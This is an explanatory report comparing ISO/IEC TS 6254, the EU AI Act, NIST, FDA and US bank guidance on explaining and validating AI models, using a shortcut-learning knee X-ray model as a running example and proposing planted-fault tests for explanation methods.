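Developers and end users need different explanations. ISO/IEC notes that developers can change the system, so they benefit from an explanation of its inner workings. An explanation for end users may put what they can understand and control ahead of accuracy about those workings. This is reasonable for a patient, who can do nothing about the hospital tag, but an engineer given the patient's version might never learn that the model uses the tag.

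TS 6254's definition of an explanation creates a similar problem because it allows either a rationale or a justification, expressed in a way that people can understand. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision, while a justification only has to give enough reason for the decision, whether or not the system used that reason. Suppose that narrowing of the joint identified arthritis perfectly. A justification based on narrowing would lead to the same answer as the tag-only model for 95% of the X-rays. It would do well on what TS 6254 calls behavioural accuracy, the match between the answers an explanation leads to and the system's actual decisions, without mentioning anything the model uses. Anyone looking for faults therefore needs a rationale.

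TS 6254 sorts methods into four technical approaches. The examples in the last column apply them to the knee model.

| Approach | Methods covered | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical analysis | Error analysis, detailed evaluation, specially built datasets, removing parts of the system | Look for lettering on the misclassified X-rays |
| Post hoc interpretation | Explanations of one prediction (local) or of the whole model (global) | Make a heatmap |
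| Inherently interpretable components | Models that people can read, or that contain explicit knowledge | Use an additive model with a "tag" column |
| Architecture- and task-driven methods | Informative features, multi-step processing, written rationales | Measure the joint first, then diagnose from the measurement |

A further classification covers the reader's needs, including their expertise and how deep or complete the explanation should be. It also covers the form of the explanation, which can be numbers, pictures, text, structured information, examples or an interactive tool. The last part covers technical constraints, such as how much access to the model a method requires.

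TS 6254 includes error analysis, which is a strength because looking at the wrong answers is one of the easiest ways to find the tag. However, it has about nine pages on post hoc methods and only about three on empirical analysis. It also has a short section on explaining data but leaves out complementary tools for analysing data, so it may not cover an audit like G-AUDIT, which looks for shortcuts before a model exists.

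The life-cycle clause covers a system from inception through development, verification and validation, deployment, monitoring, continuous validation and re-evaluation to retirement. For the three stages from development to deployment, it distinguishes work on the explanation tool from the use of explanations in that stage. During development, for example, a team might build a heatmap tool and also use heatmaps to correct the model.

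TS 6254 makes the same split for verification and validation, the stage at which a team should catch the tag before release. One section covers how to evaluate the explanation tool, and another covers how explanations help to evaluate the system. The first runs to about two pages, longer than any other section in the clause, so TS 6254 does not assume that explanations are correct. That section and an annex on concerns and limitations are both in the paid part.

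### What the EU AI Act requires

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page includes examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. Annex III lists uses like these. Annex I covers AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. The knee model would count as high-risk under Annex I if the medical device rules require an outside assessment of it.

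Under the Act, the company that develops and sells a system is the provider, and the hospital that uses it is the deployer. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the provider's duties as amended in July 2026.

Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to identify and analyse the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must test the system before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance. There are many published cases of X-ray models that learned to recognise the hospital or the scanner, so a shortcut is arguably a foreseeable risk in any new X-ray model. But a provider could set a threshold of 90% accuracy, test on images from the original hospitals, and pass with a model that relies only on the tag.

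Article 10, on data, comes closest to requiring a search for spurious features. Providers must examine their data for biases likely to affect people's health and safety, and take steps to detect and reduce them. The data must be representative and suit the setting where people will use the system. If a provider's X-rays carry a printed tag and a clinic's do not, the provider could notice the difference by comparing them. But a provider could take "bias" to mean only unfair treatment of groups such as women or older people, and never compare the tags.

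Article 10 also requires providers to write down their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". This can help reveal data that measure the wrong thing, a fault that explanation methods seldom reveal. For a model trained on billing codes, providers would have to state that the codes stand for the disease, and a reviewer could then challenge that assumption.

Under Article 11, providers must complete the technical documentation before they sell the system, and Article 18 requires them to keep it for ten years. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, including test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Article 15 requires suitable and consistent accuracy, and providers must state the level in the instructions. A provider could truthfully report the tag-only model's 95% accuracy on the test, but its accuracy would not be consistent, because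 the model fails at the clinic without tags.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to enable the people overseeing the system to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available".

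*XAI Desiderata for Ethical AI* (Němeček, Krutský and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts dispute whether the Act legally requires explanation methods. None of these articles names a method or explicitly requires providers to use one. A provider could argue that clear instructions, a calibrated risk score and a list of known weaknesses let a doctor interpret the output. A regulator could reply that no doctor can interpret a bare score from a deep network. Even if the regulator won, the provider would have to give doctors an explanation during use, which is different from using explanations to look for faults before release.

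### A right to an explanation after the decision

Article 86 gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the main elements of that decision. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the right applies when a deployer bases the decision on a system from Annex III and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

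The right covers someone refused a loan, but not a patient whose X-ray the knee model misread if the model is high-risk only because it is a medical device. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, published a contribution arguing that the right may have limited practical effect because of these restrictions and because EU data protection law already contains a similar right. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

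Complaints could reveal faults that testing missed. If many refused applicants complained after learning that their old postcode was a main element of the decision, the lender would have reason to investigate. But this happens after deployment, and it depends on applicants asking for explanations and on those explanations describing the model correctly.

### When the European rules apply

As of December 2026, providers do not yet have to comply with Articles 9 to 15. The EU postponed them in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the supporting standards were late.

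| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general start date |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products under Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including those already in use |

FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the first high-risk deadline moved by 16 months and the second by a year. Some older systems are also exempt. If a company started selling the knee model in July 2028 and never significantly changed its design, the high-risk duties would not apply to the model unless it was intended for public authorities. The Commission can also limit some duties where other product laws already give equivalent protection, so the rules for medical devices may become narrower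 before they take effect.

The amending regulation postpones the sections on high-risk systems but does not mention Article 86, so the Article 86 right to an explanation appears to have applied since the general start date. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define these do not apply to Annex III until December 2027. A deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk before then. The Commission or a court may have to settle the question.

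### The missing European standards

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, Europe's main standards bodies, to write the supporting standards. The European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. A published standard gives companies the presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed it and listed it in the Official Journal.

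The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, transparency, human oversight and accuracy, but explanation methods are not a separate area. The closest drafts that Portail Qualité lists cover transparency, human oversight, managing bias, and evaluating the accuracy of computer vision. Any of these could include a test for shortcuts or a requirement to check an explanation method.

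To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft can skip its final vote if the earlier public consultation goes well. In that case, they will address comments from the consultation in the next version. If an expert points out during the consultation that a draft lacks a test for spurious features, the test may therefore not be added until that version.

TS 6254 can't fill the gap by itself, because it gives no presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 42001 can't either, because the Commission considers its goals and definitions out of line with the quality management system that the Act requires.

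### American guidance

In January 2023, NIST, the US government's standards agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It calls for AI models to be "explained, validated, and documented", and for developers to record how far the results hold outside the conditions of development. It also calls for checking whether the tests themselves are effective. NIST's playbook for the framework suggests trying out explanation methods before deployment and getting feedback from users and affected people. These people are more likely to notice a confusing explanation than a false one, because they can't see what the model computed.

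The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell many medical devices in the United States, so its guidance matters more for the knee model. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommended test data independent of the training data and separate results for relevant groups of patients. Testing on images from a clinic that prints no tag would reveal the fault without any explanation method. Heatmaps would be part of the product under review if the device showed them to doctors, but not if engineers used them only for their own checks.

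The oldest of these texts is the guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011, five years before LIME was published. It called for people independent of a model's developers to check whether its design was sound, compare its predictions with real outcomes, and record their work. It also recommended making small changes to a model's inputs, where appropriate, to see whether the output stayed within an expected range. This is close to a counterfactual edit. If changing an applicant's postcode made the risk estimate jump, for example, the bank would have reason to investigate.

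The 2011 guidance defined a model broadly, as a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, so a strict bank could treat SHAP itself as a model and validate it too. US agencies can replace their guidance without a vote in Congress, so a developer should check for later versions of all three texts.

### Three questions about each text

| Text | Must a developer look for spurious features? | Must a developer validate the explanation method? | Must a developer record the result? |
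|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | No, but finding wrong reasons is an objective | No, but it has guidance on evaluation | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not by name; data checks for harmful bias may cover them | Not by name | Yes, for required tests |
| NIST framework (2023) | Not by name; voluntary checks on how far results generalise | Voluntary; the playbook suggests testing it | Voluntary |
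| FDA draft (2025) | Not by name; independent test data may expose them | Not by name; heatmaps shown to doctors are part of the product | Recommended in the application to sell the device |
| US bank guidance (2011) | Not by name; recommends checks of design and inputs | Only if the bank treats it as a model | Recommended |

The strongest duties are to keep records. Under the AI Act, a provider of the knee model could keep signed test reports for ten years even if no test had included an untagged X-ray from an arthritic patient. After a failure, an investigator could still use the reports to see which tests the provider had left out. The reports would be more useful before release if the provider also had to record which shortcuts it had looked for and how.

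Validating the explanation method gets the least attention. Clark's experiment showed that heatmaps can mark a watermark that a network never learned to rely on. A provider that documented such a heatmap in good faith could report a nonexistent fault, or spend time on it and miss a real one.

### Whether rules should name a method

Němeček and colleagues argue that the right method depends on the application and the audience. They propose choosing methods by six qualities: whether an explanation is faithful to the model, robust to small changes, easy to understand, possible to check against expert knowledge, useful for changing the outcome, and practical to compute. In their example, a school is considering software that monitors exams for cheating. The school would want explanations that staff can compare with what they know about cheating, while a student accused by the software would need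 one that is easy to understand and helps to change the result, so no single method is likely to be best for both.

Explanation methods change faster than the law, which is another reason to leave the choice of method open. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and its last high-risk rules for new products apply in 2028. Researchers introduced activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders in between. A law that required SHAP, for example, could have forced developers of language models to spend money on a method designed for other purposes. It would also have given official status to a method that gives weight to features unrelated to the label. Some of the best ways to find the hospital tag, such as erasing it or testing the model at another hospital, don't require an explanation method.

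The argument against leaving the choice of method open is that a developer can pick whichever one makes the model look sound. In the earlier worked example, integrated gradients gave the tag a score of 0 on an untagged X-ray, although the model relied on the tag. A developer could file correct scores like this for a hundred untagged X-rays without revealing that reliance.

Haufe and colleagues also question two of the qualities that Němeček's group recommends. One is agreement with expert knowledge, since a doctor might reject a sound model because it uses a suppressor, such as age when used only to adjust a blood pressure reading. The other is usefulness for changing the outcome. An explanation might tell a loan applicant which detail to change to get a better score, but that change might not make the applicant any more likely to repay.

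These objections support a rule that lets developers choose the method but requires them to show that it works for the purpose they claim. They do not support a law that names a particular method, since Haufe and colleagues criticise most of the popular ones. For the knee model, a standard could require the developer to train 20 copies with a planted tag and 20 without, confirm by editing images that only the first group relies on the tag, and then apply the chosen method to all 40. To pass, the method would have to flag at least 18 of the faulty copies and at most 2 of the sound ones. Flagging copies by coin toss would catch at least 18 of the faulty ones only about once in 5,000 attempts, and flagging every copy would fail on the sound ones.

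Such a test would fit under Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. A harmonised standard could add the details. The main difficulty is cost. A device company can afford to train 40 copies of a ResNet-50, but the developer of a large language model could not afford to train 40 copies of it and would have to plant faults by fine-tuning instead. Faults planted this way may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident. Passing would also show only that the method can detect a tag. A developer worried about blur, scanner brightness or a proxy label would need another test for each. No one has yet worked out a planted-fault test for shortcuts that nobody has thought of.
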